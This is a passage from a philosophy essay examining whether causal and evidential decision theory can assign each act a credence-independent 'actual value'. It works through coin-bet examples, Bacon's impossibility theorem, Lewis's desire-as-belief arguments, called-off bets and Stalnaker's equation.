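The fortune-teller case caused a problem because Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences to determine how likely heads is, given acceptance. Williams points out that the formula can use objective chances instead. The actual value of A in w is then the average utility of worlds, weighted by their chances in w conditional on A. This gives a score for a version of CDT in the style of Brian Skyrms, which weights utilities by the agent's expectation of those conditional chances. The score is consistent with Zhang's theorem because a world's chances are part of the world and do not change with the agent's opinions.

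The late coin bet now has three candidate scores for accepting:

| World | Selection function | Degrees of truth | Chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, heads | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Accept, tails | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Reject | 5 or −1 | 2 | 2 |

The chance-based score requires neither conditional excluded middle nor partial truth. But it gives accepting a score of 2 even in the world where the agent accepts and wins $5, so an agent who is certain of winning would still value the ticket at $2. It is odd to call this score an *actual* value, because it is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, and is the same whether the bet wins or loses. Someone who wants the score to measure how well an act turns out has a reason to prefer one of the other columns.

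This version still faces some indeterminacy, because it needs definite chances. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Joyce asks us to imagine having one more child than we ever actually have, and to say what the chance is that she would grow up to be a dentist. He thinks there is no answer. Lewis had misgivings on the same point. A coin is an unusually simple case, because everyone agrees on what its chances would be.

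### Is the theory causal?

The first column of the table uses counterfactuals and doesn't mention causes. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that what an act causes can differ from what would happen if the agent did it, and that the better theory evaluates an act by the outcomes that would probably obtain if the agent did it. He considers this a rival to causal decision theory "properly so called". In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock at it. If you throw too, your rock will knock the other one aside and break the window, and you will have wasted some energy. Your throw would cause the window to break, but you have no reason to throw because the window would break anyway.

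Gallow agrees about the window, but he thinks counterfactual decision theory is the most popular form of CDT rather than a competitor to it. He notes that every existing version of CDT also advises against throwing. In his view, CDT evaluates an act by what it *influences*, and your throw has no influence over whether the window breaks, even though it would cause the breaking. He argues that Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories with counterfactuals, and that Skyrms was willing to accept such a formulation.

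Another of Hedden's cases concerns acts that are good in themselves. You can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home, and someone has already prepared either cake or jello for dinner. You like walks and you like cake. Hedden worries that a causal theory will ignore the pleasure of the walk, because going for a walk does not cause itself. Gallow answers by giving the worlds utilities of 4 for a walk and cake, 2 for a walk and jello, 2 for sitting and cake, and 0 for sitting and jello, with a credence of one quarter in each. Lewis's formula then gives the walk 3 and sitting 1. The score built from the selection function gives the same result, since u(f(A,w)) is the utility of a whole world, including what the agent does in it.

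The disagreement is mostly about words, but Hedden's fallback options affect whether there is a score. He is inclined to accept that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In case there isn't, he offers two ways to adapt his theory, which Gallow sets out. The first uses Lewis-style dependency hypotheses, defined by what is counterfactually independent of the choice, and it has the same trouble with the fortune-teller. The second uses imaging, and it keeps a credence-independent score if the shares are fixed.

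### From values back to counterfactuals

So far we have derived the scores from counterfactuals. Bacon also proved a theorem that lets us derive the counterfactuals from the scores, because scores of this kind fix a unique selection function. If every world has a different utility, the score of an act A in a world w is the utility of exactly one world, which must be f(A,w). In the late coin bet, if accepting scores 5 in a world where the agent rejects, then the coin would have landed heads in that world had the agent accepted.

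We can use this to define the counterfactual. Suppose someone cares only about whether B is true, and assigns utility 1 to every world where it is and 0 to every other world. "If A were true, B would be" is true in w just when the actual value of A in w, for that person, is 1. Someone who finds actual value easier to grasp than the nearness of worlds can therefore start from actual value. Actual value is usually explained as how good things *would* be if the agent did the act, so this definition may seem circular. The theorem shows that each notion determines the other, but not which is more basic.

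The reversal suggests a reply to the objection about free-floating facts. A person who turns down the late coin bet may well wonder how much they would have won. If the answer is either $5 or −$1, even if it is vague and unknowable, then there is a fact about how the coin would have landed, and conditional excluded middle holds in this case. The critic can reply that the right answer is $2, but nobody who accepts this bet ever gains $2.

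## Why the same construction fails for evidential decision theory

CDT's score for accepting in the reject worlds came from the selection function. EDT has no selection function, so it would need another way to assign numbers to worlds such that J(A) was always their expectation. Bacon's Theorem 1 shows that no assignment can do this, and the late coin bet is enough to prove it.

### Two demands on one world

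The late coin bet has three worlds, and a score for accepting must give a number to each of them. Consider four agents with different credences:

| The agent's credences | J(accept) | What the score of accepting must be |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of accept-heads | 5 | 5 in accept-heads |
| Certain of accept-tails | −1 | −1 in accept-tails |
| Half in accept-heads, half in reject | 5 | 5 in reject |
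| Half in accept-tails, half in reject | −1 | −1 in reject |

The first two rows follow from the rule that a score must equal utility in worlds where the agent does the act. The rule does not determine the score of accepting in the reject world, which we call r.

The third agent is unsure whether it will accept, but is certain that if it accepts, the coin lands heads, so J(accept) is 5. The expected score is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × r, where r is the score of the reject world. This equals 5 only if r = 5. The fourth agent is certain that if it accepts, the coin lands tails, so J(accept) is −1. The expected score is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × r, which equals −1 only if r = −1. The reject world can't have both scores, so EDT has no score for accepting.

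Splitting the reject world, which solved a similar problem for CDT, doesn't help EDT. One agent can divide its credence between accept-heads and the reject world in which the coin would have landed heads. Another can divide its credence between accept-tails and that same reject world. The first agent again requires a score of 5 in the reject world, and the second requires −1. CDT avoids this conflict because it values accepting at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = $2 for the second agent, whereas EDT values it at −$1.

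### The theorem and its assumptions

The proof generalises beyond coins. Suppose an act A is true in two worlds, x and y, that differ in utility, and false in a third world, z. Then no credence-independent score has J(A) as its expectation under every credence function that gives A positive probability. If the agent is certain of x, the score at x must be u(x). If the agent's credence is split evenly between x and z, J(A) is still u(x), so the score at z must also be u(x). The same argument with y requires the score at z to be u(y), which is impossible because u(x) and u(y) differ.

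Both assumptions about the worlds are necessary. If A is true in every world, conditionalising on A changes nothing, so J(A) is the ordinary expectation of utility and u is the score. If all the worlds where A is true are equally good, J(A) is the same number whatever the agent believes, and a constant score works. For example, rejecting the coin bet has a score of 0 in every world. But any act that the agent could fail to do, and whose outcome could be better or worse, satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

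One might object to the credence functions instead. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent is never certain of anything that could have been otherwise, and each of the four agents gives at least one world a probability of zero. We can avoid this objection with a little algebra. Let p be the agent's credence that it accepts, and let h be its credence in heads given that it accepts. The evidential worth of accepting is

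J(accept) = 5h − (1 − h) = 6h − 1,

which does not depend on p. If the score is s in accept-heads, t in accept-tails and r in reject, its expectation is

p × [hs + (1 − h)t] + (1 − p) × r.

If h is fixed and p varies between 0 and 1, J stays the same, so the expectation must too. This is possible only if the part in square brackets equals r. The whole expectation is then r, so r = 6h − 1. The reject world must therefore have a score of 3.8 for an agent with h = 0.8, but 0.2 for an agent with h = 0.2. So the conflict arises even if every agent gives every world nonzero credence.

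The conflict disappears if everyone has the same h, as it did for the agents who match their credences to a known chance.

### Averaging two agents

The mixture test leads to the same result. Suppose one agent has credence 1/2 in accept-heads and 1/2 in reject, so that J(accept) is 5, and another is certain of accept-tails, so that J(accept) is −1. If J were the expectation of a fixed score, J(accept) under the average of their credence functions would be (5 − 1)/2 = 2. It is actually 1, because the averaged function gives accept-tails twice the probability of accept-heads.

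The average gives accept-heads a probability of 0.25, accept-tails 0.5 and reject 0.25. The probability of accepting is 0.75, so

J(accept) = [0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1)] / 0.75 = 1.

As with the two agents who trusted fortune-tellers, the agent who is more confident of accepting has more influence on the result, because J divides by the probability of the act. Here the second agent's value counts twice as much as the first's, so the result is (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1. The values average properly only if the two agents are equally confident of doing A or agree on its value.

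### Learning that one will act

Dividing by P(A) also means that J(A) stays the same when the agent learns for certain that it will do A. The agent's new credences are its old ones conditional on A, and conditionalising on A again changes nothing.

The expectation of a fixed score can change. Return to the early coin bet, and suppose the agent has these credences:

| World | Credence | Actual value of accepting | Credence after learning that it accepts |
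|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, heads | 0.4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Accept, tails | 0.1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Reject, heads | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Reject, tails | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |

This agent treats its own acceptance as a sign that the coin landed heads. Before it learns what it will do, heads and tails are equally likely, and the expected actual value of accepting is $2. After it learns that it accepts, the probability of heads is 0.8 and the expected actual value is $3.80. The agent has received good news about the coin, so it has reason to value the ticket more. The evidential worth of accepting is $3.80 both before and after the agent learns that it accepts.

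No other score will work either. Any score for EDT must equal utility whenever the agent does A, so its expectation *conditional on A* is always J(A). Its unconditional expectation is also J(A) only if learning A leaves the expectation unchanged, so the act would have to give no evidence about the score, whatever the agent's credences are.

Only a constant score meets this requirement. If the score differed between a world x where the agent does A and a world z where it does not, learning A would change the expectation for anyone undecided between x and z. The score must therefore be the same for every such pair x and z, and so in every world. The score for accepting the coin bet can't be constant, because it must be 5 in one world and −1 in another.

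*Supposition and Choice* traces the whole dispute between evidential and causal decision theory to whether beliefs are revised by conditionalising or by imaging. Zhang's theorem agrees with Bacon's here, because conditionalising is not a form of general imaging.

### Desire as belief

Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, a reprint of a paper from 1988, had already used this feature of J for a different purpose. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that a desire must be present as well. Lewis's opponent replies that a rational person who believes something to be good thereby desires it. Lewis turned this reply into an equation. For every proposition A there is another proposition, written Å and pronounced "A-halo", which we can read as "A is good". The desire-as-belief thesis is that

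J(A) = P(Å)

for every rational agent, once we rescale utilities to lie between 0 and 1.

Since a credence is the expectation of a truth value, the thesis is that EDT has a score that is always 1 or 0. The thesis also has its quantifiers in the order a score requires. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) notes that Lewis chooses the halo before the credences, so each A has a single Å, "etched in stone", whoever is considering it.

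The simpler version of Lewis's argument comes from his sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996). Suppose an agent learns A. J(A) stays the same, so if the thesis holds both before and after, the probability of Å must stay the same too. A and Å must therefore be independent under every rational credence function:

P(Å | A) = P(Å).

New information can easily make independent propositions dependent. Suppose A and Å are independent, and each of the four combinations of their truth and falsity has probability 1/4. The agent then learns only that at least one of A and Å is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and each of the other three now has probability 1/3. The probability of Å has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2, because A is true in two of the remaining combinations and Å is true in one of those two. The thesis therefore fails for this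 agent now, even if it held before.

In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) reports that Lewis extended the result to goodness that comes in degrees, where an agent desires A as much as it expects A to be good. That version is very close to the claim that Theorem 1 refutes. However, Lewis's argument also depends on what an agent could learn, and Williams doubts that someone can always learn a plain fact without changing any of their opinions about what is good. Bacon's proof avoids this difficulty because it compares credence functions regardless of how anyone came to have them.

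Philosophers also disagree about whether learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. Lewis assumed that it does, but Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reply in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that this conflicts with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's theory, which sets the desirability of a tautology at zero. Once an agent is certain of A, A is as desirable as a tautology, so its desirability falls to zero however welcome the news was.

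This objection does not show that a suitable score exists. On Jeffrey's scale, the desirability of A is J(A) − E[u], since the evidential worth of a tautology is the ordinary expectation of utility. Suppose this difference were the expectation of some fixed score. Adding u(w) to that score in each world w would give a fixed score whose expectation is J(A), which is impossible by Theorem 1.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, objects to a different step in Lewis's argument. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the probability of Å must always equal P(H | A). On this view, the probability of Å is already conditional on A, so learning A can't change it, and Lewis was wrong to treat A and Å as two separate regions of possibility.

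Campbell anticipates the reply that there may be no such proposition as Å, since Lewis had argued earlier that no proposition has a probability that always matches a conditional probability. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and that Lewis's earlier results are controversial. But if a proposition is a fixed set of worlds, the late coin bet supports the reply. Let winning have utility 1 and losing have utility 0, so that J(accept) is the probability of heads given acceptance. No set of worlds always has this probability, because an agent undecided between accept-heads and reject would need the reject world to be in the set, while an agent undecided between accept-tails and reject would need it to be outside.

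Hájek and Pettit defend the desire-as-belief thesis by letting Å vary with the agent's beliefs and desires. This blocks Lewis's argument, because Å can shift whenever the credences do. Lewis foresaw this version and called it "too easy", since for any agent there is almost always some proposition whose probability happens to equal J(A). Hájek and Pettit reply that some accounts of goodness make it depend partly on the agent's state of mind, so letting Å vary need not be arbitrary. Bradley and Stefánsson also find a consistent version, which likewise requires that the contents of propositions about value can vary.

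Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing to an extent equal to its expected goodness, and shows that this is consistent with decision theory. The goodness in this proposal can belong to whole worlds and be averaged conditional on A, which gives J(A). The proposal therefore doesn't imply the claim that Bacon refutes, which is that A has a goodness of its own, fixed in each world, whose expectation under the agent's present credences is J(A).

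### Whether causal decision theory escapes

Although Lewis favoured CDT as a theory of choice, he stated the desire-as-belief thesis in terms of J. As Hájek and Pettit explain, he thought J measures how desirable something is and CDT measures how much an act merits choosing. Williams supports this distinction with a case in which someone who has faced Newcomb's problem wakes up the next day with no memory of the choice. Many people would say that this person should hope to have taken one box, even if taking both was rational.

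Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that Lewis's opponent can escape the refutation by adopting a version of CDT. According to Williams, they object to separating desirability from choiceworthiness because it would be odd to want an act to happen, all things considered, and be able to bring it about, yet be rational in doing the opposite. If S measures desire, the first step of Lewis's argument fails, because learning A can change S(A). In the early coin bet above, learning A raised S from $2 to $3.80.

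Williams thinks this escape works for only one version of CDT. He replaces *learning* A with *supposing* A in the way CDT does, and assumes that supposing A twice has the same effect as supposing it once. Supposing A then leaves the causal worth of A unchanged, just as learning A leaves J(A) unchanged. To derive a contradiction, we still need to know how supposing A affects the probability of Å.

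For Lewis's own version of CDT, Williams considers agents who are certain which dependency hypothesis is true. For them, supposing A amounts to conditionalising on A, so the original refutation applies. The fortune-teller case relied on the same fact. A similar argument works against chance-based CDT for agents who know all the chances, with chances in place of credences.

That result is compatible with the chance-based score for the late coin bet, because the simple desire-as-belief thesis requires a proposition and not just a score. A proposition's truth value is always 0 or 1. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the chance-based score of accepting is one half in every world, so it can't be the truth value of a proposition. Chance-based CDT can therefore have a score even if no proposition plays the part of Å.

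Stalnaker's version avoids the contradiction. Here Å means "if A were true, G would be true", where G is the proposition that things turn out well. In Stalnaker's logic, supposing A and then asking what would be true if A were true gives the same answer as asking without first supposing A. Supposing A therefore doesn't change the probability of Å, as the thesis requires. This Å is the counterfactual that Bacon's theorem recovers from the actual values of someone who cares only about G.

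Williams nevertheless rejects imaging as a guide to action. Suppose the devil offers a game with a very long series of fair coin flips. If every flip lands heads, the player goes to hell. Otherwise the player gets two sweets, and anyone who refuses to play gets one. The chance of hell is tiny, but hell is bad enough to make playing a terrible idea. But on some theories of counterfactuals, including Williams's own, if someone doesn't play, it is simply true that the coins wouldn't all have landed heads if they had. Imaging then gives hell no weight and recommends playing.

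The case is an objection to combining imaging with those theories of counterfactuals. Someone whose credence in "the coins would all land heads" matched the chance of that outcome would refuse to play. Williams argues that a general rule requiring this match leads to impossibility results much like Lewis's. Even if he is right, the derivation of CDT's score still holds, because it works for any credences. The open question is whether an agent who uses the score will choose well.

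### Agents who think the choice and the coin are independent

The agent with credences of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 is unusual, because most people don't think that their decision to buy a ticket reveals how a covered coin has landed. A defender of EDT could propose that a score need only work for ordinary agents. In the early coin bet, we can interpret this as a restriction to credence functions under which the choice and the coin are independent, so that the probability of heads is the same whether or not the agent accepts. For every such agent who gives accepting some credence,

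J(accept) = 5 × P(heads | accept) − P(tails | accept) = 5 × P(heads) − P(tails).

The right-hand side is the expectation of a score that is 5 in both heads worlds and −1 in both tails worlds. Within this restricted class, EDT therefore has the same score for accepting as CDT. If the class includes every credence function under which the choice and the coin are independent, this is the only score that works.

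This result follows from the definitions of J and S and is not one of Bacon's theorems. It is consistent with his footnote 17, which correctly says that his argument is not confined to cases where an act is evidence about its own value. Theorem 1 establishes that no single score works for all credence functions. Its proof assumes nothing about causes, or about what the act's value would be in worlds where the agent does something else, so the theorem is not peculiar to Newcomb's problem. The derivation here establishes that one score works for a smaller class of credence functions, on each of which accepting is no evidence about the coin.

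A proposed score that equals utility where the agent does the act fails for exactly those agents who treat the act as evidence about that score. Different scores fail for different agents, so we can't identify these agents until we have chosen a score. In the late coin bet, a score of 5 in the reject world works for the agent undecided between accept-heads and reject, but fails for the agent undecided between accept-tails and reject. A score of −1 fails for the first agent and works for the second.

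A defender of EDT who restricts the credence functions also has to justify the restriction. One difficulty with requiring independence is that averaging can destroy it. Suppose one agent is 90 per cent confident of accepting and 80 per cent confident of heads, and another is 10 per cent confident of accepting and 20 per cent confident of heads. Both regard the choice and the coin as independent. The average of their credence functions gives the four worlds probabilities of 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37, so accepting is evidence for heads. J(accept) is then $3.44, while S(accept) is $2. Someone who trusted both agents equally, and so adopted the average of their opinions, would have a credence function outside the restricted class.

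We also need to choose which states the act should be independent of. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts, but different sets of states can meet this requirement depending on whether the independence is causal or evidential. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, although the choice is evidence about them. Whether the prediction is correct is evidentially independent of the choice, because the agent is 99 per cent confident in the prediction whichever option it chooses.

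Suppose we consider only agents who regard the predictor's accuracy as independent of their choice. Let taking one box score $1,000,000 in worlds where the prediction is correct and $0 in worlds where it is wrong. For the agent in the example, the expectation of this score is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, which is the evidential worth of taking one box. So EDT has a score here too, but a strange one. If the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty, the prediction was correct, so taking one box scores $1,000,000, even though taking only the opaque box would have yielded nothing. CDT's score for taking one box in the same world is $0.

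Restricting credences can therefore give EDT a score, but the score depends on which restriction is used. Bacon admits that the right restriction is unknown.

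## Repairs: scores that depend on beliefs, and scores built from indicative conditionals

A defender of EDT who doesn't want to restrict the credence functions can let the score depend on the agent's credences. Theorem 1 rules out a single score for all agents, but not a separate score for each agent.

Take the late coin bet, and an agent with a credence of 0.25 in accept-heads, 0.25 in accept-tails and 0.5 in reject. J(accept) is $2. Let h, t and r be the scores of accepting in those three worlds. For the expected score to be right for this agent, we need only

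0.25h + 0.25t + 0.5r = 2.

This equation has infinitely many solutions. Philosophers have proposed several of them, for quite different reasons.

### Multiplying utility by evidence

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein hold that a rational agent ranks acts by its best estimates of their value. On their view, the agent makes all of these estimates with its present credences, so the weights are the same for every act, and EDT and CDT disagree about which score to estimate. Konek and Levinstein contrast this with Joyce's account, on which both theories average the same utilities using weights that change with the act, but disagree about how to suppose that the agent does the act.

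The score they attribute to EDT is

v_A(w) = [P(w | A) / P(w)] × u(w).

The fraction is the agent's credence in w given A, divided by the agent's present credence in w. It is above 1 if A is evidence for w and below 1 if A is evidence against it. An act therefore scores well in a desirable world to the extent that it is evidence for that world. Konek and Levinstein favour a causal version, which replaces P(w | A) with the probability of w under the causal supposition of A.

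In the late coin bet, learning that the agent accepts would double its credence in each accept world, from 0.25 to 0.5. Accepting therefore scores 10 in accept-heads and −2 in accept-tails. It scores 0 in reject, which has no probability given acceptance. The expectation is

0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = $2.

This works for any act, as long as every world has nonzero probability, because the P(w) in the expectation cancels the P(w) in the fraction and leaves P(w | A) × u(w).

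However, the agent gains $5 in the accept-heads world, not $10. In worlds where the agent does A, the fraction is always 1/P(A), so the score grows as the agent becomes less likely to do A. Suppose its credence in accepting falls from 0.5 to 0.25, still divided equally between heads and tails. The scores become 20, −4 and 0. The price, the prize and the coin have not changed, and J(accept) is still $2. It is hard to see why winning should be twice as good, and losing twice as bad, for someone who was less likely to buy the ticket.

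This score depends on the agent's beliefs only through P(A), so the same score works for all agents who are equally confident of accepting, whatever they think about the coin. This fits the earlier result that J averages properly for two agents who are equally confident of doing A.

The score also depends on where we put the zero of utility. Suppose the agent has $10 in savings and we add this to the utility of every world, so the utilities become 15, 9 and 10. Accepting is now worth $12 and rejecting $10, still a difference of $2, so the agent should still accept. But the scores change in the accept-tails world, where the agent pays $1 and gets nothing back. Without the savings, accepting scores −2 there and rejecting scores 0. With them, accepting scores 18 and rejecting still scores 0, so accepting now scores higher even though the agent loses the bet.

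Konek and Levinstein accept that their kind of score needs a meaningful zero. They argue that it has one because an act's causal impact has one: an act cannot help at all to make a contradiction true, so its impact on a contradiction is the lowest possible. But this argument supplies a zero only for the fraction, and the reversal in accept-tails comes from moving the zero of utility, the other factor in the product.

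They also consider the objection that the score is "doubly subjective", since it depends on both the agent's desires and credences. They reply, for the causal version, that we could replace the fraction with a number that measures the act's objective impact on w. The agent's best estimate of that number, given w, would be the fraction, so the expected scores would not change. They say a similar reply is available to EDT. But if each world fixes the number, it can't equal the fraction for every agent. In accept-heads it would have to be 2 for the agent who is 50 per cent confident of accepting, and 4 for the agent who is 25 per cent confident.

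A further worry is that the construction works for too many decision rules, because P(w) still cancels if we replace P(w | A) with any other probability function. Maximin, for example, puts probability 1 on accept-tails, the worst world in which the agent accepts. The fraction there is 1/0.25 = 4, so accepting scores −4 in accept-tails and 0 elsewhere. The expectation of this score is −$1, which is the value maximin gives to accepting. If a belief-dependent score of this kind were enough, maximin would also be a theory of expected value.

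### Value as its own expectation

Another solution is to give accepting a score of 2 in all three worlds. Bacon associates this approach with Broome. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, Broome argues that the relation "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so an "expectational" function can represent it, which values an uncertain prospect at the average value of its possible results. If accepting the ticket is such a prospect, and J gives the average, then the goodness of accepting is $2 however the coin lands, so its value equals its own expectation.

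This is the constant score that any theory can have, but Broome's view gives a reason for using it. We call a bet good even after it has lost, and we may mean that it was worth its price given what the buyer believed. But Bacon's complaint about the constant score still applies, because this kind of goodness doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

Bacon adds a more technical objection, which is that people can be uncertain about their own credences. Suppose the agent's credence in heads, given that it accepts, is in fact 0.5, but the agent isn't sure of this. It thinks it equally likely that this credence is 0.5 or 0.8. J(accept) would be $2 in the first case and $3.80 in the second. If the actual value of accepting in a world is whatever J(accept) is according to the agent's credences in that world, the agent's expectation of the actual value is

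0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3.80 = $2.90.

But J(accept) is $2, because J uses the credences the agent really has. The value is no longer its own expectation.

One could answer that the score should use the agent's actual credences in every world, including worlds where the agent has different ones. That restores the constant 2. But then, in a world where the agent is 80 per cent confident of heads, the value of accepting depends on credences the agent does not have there. A more natural answer would be that a rational agent always knows its own credences. But this again restricts the credence functions, and EDT does not seem to need the restriction, because the formula for J applies to an agent's credences whether or not the agent knows them.

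The same objection applies to Konek and Levinstein's score. Suppose the agent is actually 50 per cent confident of accepting, but thinks its confidence is equally likely to be 50 or 25 per cent. It expects a score of 15 in accept-heads and −3 in accept-tails, so the expectation is 0.25 × 15 + 0.25 × (−3) = $3, which is also too high.

### The called-off bet

The most attractive of these scores equals utility in the worlds where the agent does A, and equals J(A) everywhere else. In the late coin bet, accepting scores 5 in accept-heads, −1 in accept-tails and 2 in reject. The expectation is

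0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = $2.

This is true in general because the average utility across the worlds where the agent does A is J(A), and the score in every other world is also J(A).

The idea comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who explained conditional probability through bets. *Compound conditionals as random quantities and Boolean algebras* (Flaminio, Gilio and colleagues, 2022) sets out his scheme. Someone names a fair price for a bet that pays an uncertain amount of money and takes effect only if a certain condition is true. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) describes the same arrangement as one in which the bettor gets a refund if the condition is false.

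A spectator who wants to bet on how the agent will do could pay $2 for the agent's net gain, on condition that the agent accepts the ticket. The spectator would receive $5 if the agent accepts and wins, owe a further $1 if the agent accepts and loses, and get the $2 back if the agent turns down the ticket. The called-off score is what the spectator receives in each world, not counting the price: 5, −1 and 2.

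We can find the refund without mentioning conditional probability. Require that the score equal utility in the accept worlds, and that its value r in the reject world be its own expectation. Then

r = 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5r,

so 0.5r = 1 and r = 2. Whenever the agent gives A some probability, the only solution is J(A). This makes sense for a refund, since calling off a bet should leave the bettor neither richer nor poorer.

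Stalnaker and Jeffrey used the same device in their paper "Conditionals as Random Variables". They allow a conditional to have a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true) in a world. "If the agent accepts, the coin lands heads" has the value 1 in the accept-heads world and 0 in the accept-tails world. In the reject world, its value is the agent's credence in heads given acceptance, which is 0.5. The expectation of these values is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the conditional probability. If we average the utilities of winning and losing in each world, weighted by the values of the two conditionals there, we get the called-off score again.

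A summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, presents Stalnaker and Jeffrey's project as an attempt to avoid a proof by Lewis, described below. The dissertation *Aspects of the Meaning and Use of Conditionals* also treats conditionals as random variables with values between 0 and 1, to restore the connection between the probability of a conditional and the probability that it is true.

Here are the three scores for accepting, for the agent with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5:

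| World | Konek and Levinstein | Constant | Called-off bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, heads | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Accept, tails | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Reject | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Expectation | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bacon complains that there are infinitely many scores like these, and nothing singles out one as the actual value. The numbers −1, 5 and 2 also have an expectation of $2 for this agent, even though accepting and winning scores −1 while accepting and losing scores 5.

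The complaint is weaker against the called-off bet than against the others. It seems reasonable to require that an act the agent performs be exactly as good as the world it is part of. Konek and Levinstein's score and the constant score both break this rule. In the late coin bet, this rule alone means the reject world must score 2, so the called-off score is the only one left for this agent.

In the early coin bet, though, there are two reject worlds, and the rule fixes only their average. If each of the four worlds has probability 1/4, the reject worlds could score 2 and 2, or 5 and −1, or 100 and −96. A refund gives 2 and 2, which is a sensible way to settle a cancelled bet, but the declined ticket would have paid 5 and −1.

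A defender of EDT can't simply switch to 5 and −1, because the expectation of those values is too low for the earlier agent who treats acceptance as evidence of heads. For that agent, the refund has to rise to $3.80 in both reject worlds, including the one where the coin shows tails.

The numbers 5, −1 and 2 also made up the score that CDT gave to accepting in the late coin bet, if statements about the unflipped coin can be half true. The causal and called-off scores agree for an agent who considers heads and tails equally likely given acceptance. But the 2 in the causal score comes from the fairness of the coin, so it stays the same for an agent who trusts a fortune-teller. In the called-off score, that number depends on the agent's opinion, so two people with the same desires can turn down the same ticket in the same world, and accepting will score 3.80 for one and 0.20 for the other.

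The logicians who work with de Finetti's idea acknowledge that the values depend on belief. Flaminio and colleagues note that different conditional probabilities generally define different random quantities for the same conditional. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) likewise says that the value when the condition is false depends "subjectively" on the assessed probability. This dependence is harmless in a theory of betting prices, because a person's price for a bet is supposed to reflect their opinions, but it is a problem for a score that those opinions are supposed to be about.

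Uncertainty about one's own credences is a problem here too, though a smaller one than before. If the agent expects the refund to be $2.90, as in the earlier example, the expectation of the whole score is $1 + 0.5 × $2.90 = $2.45 instead of $2.

### "If you accept" and "if you accepted"

Williams suggests a different repair. CDT's score is built from counterfactuals, such as "if the agent were to accept, it would win". We could build a score in the same way from indicative conditionals, such as "if the agent accepts, it wins". Konek and Levinstein use the standard example to show that the two kinds of conditional differ. We can be almost certain that if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, because we know somebody killed him. We can also be almost certain that if Oswald *had* not killed Kennedy, no one else *would* have.

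The indicative conditional sounds closer to EDT, since it concerns what is the case on the assumption that the agent does the act. Following Stalnaker's theory, let g(A,w) be the world that is actual if A is true, according to w. The new score is

v_A(w) = u(g(A,w)).

The derivation of CDT's score never relied on causes, so we can repeat it here. Write A → w for "if A is true, w is the actual world". The expectation of the new score is

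Σ P(A → w) × u(w).

J(A) has P(w | A) in place of P(A → w). For the two to be equal whatever the agent's utilities are, we therefore need

P(A → w) = P(w | A)

for every world w. (To see that nothing weaker is enough, give one world utility 1 and all the others utility 0.) The general claim that the probability of "if A, then C" equals P(C | A), where A has positive probability, is known as *Stalnaker's equation* or Stalnaker's thesis. Ernest Adams defended a closely related idea.

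The equation is very plausible in simple cases. Someone rolls a fair die out of sight. How likely is it that, if the number is even, it is greater than three? Most people will consider the three even numbers, see that two are greater than three, and answer two thirds, which is the conditional probability.

At first, it also seems to work in the late coin bet. As with CDT, we split the reject world in two, with "if the agent accepts, the coin lands heads" true in one part and "if the agent accepts, the coin lands tails" true in the other. If each of the four worlds has a credence of 0.25, accepting scores 5, −1, 5 and −1, so its expected score is $2, the same as J(accept).

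Now suppose the agent learns that accept-tails is false, and nothing else. (Perhaps someone tells it only that it does not lose a dollar.) The three remaining worlds each have a credence of one third:

| World | Old credence | New credence | Indicative score of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Accept, tails | 1/4 | 0 | −1 |
| Reject, heads if accepted | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5 |
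| Reject, tails if accepted | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1 |

J(accept) is now $5, because accept-heads is the only accept world left, but the expected score is (5 + 5 − 1)/3 = $3. Stalnaker's equation no longer holds. The conditional "if the agent accepts, the coin lands heads" is true in two of the three remaining worlds, so its probability is 2/3, although the probability of heads given acceptance is 1.

The figure of 2/3 is odd in itself, because an agent who knows that it does not both accept and get tails should surely be certain that *if* it accepts, the coin lands heads. One natural response is that the meaning of an indicative conditional depends on what we know. On this view, "if A" selects an A-world that is still possible given what we know. Accept-tails is no longer possible after the news, so g should send the last world in the table to accept-heads. Accepting then scores $5 in all the remaining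 worlds, so the expected score is $5, as EDT requires.

But the score in that last world has risen from −1 to 5 only because the agent learned something, so the score again depends on the agent's information. This is unavoidable by Theorem 1, because if g stays fixed, the score is credence-independent and its expectation can't always be J(A).

### Lewis's triviality result

Lewis published a result in 1976 that covers this example. Except in trivial cases, no fixed interpretation of "if" makes the equation true for every credence function. He returned to the subject in *Probabilities of Conditionals II* to close some loopholes. There he says that the "nicest explanation" would be that the truth conditions of conditionals guarantee the equation, but that this can't be right.

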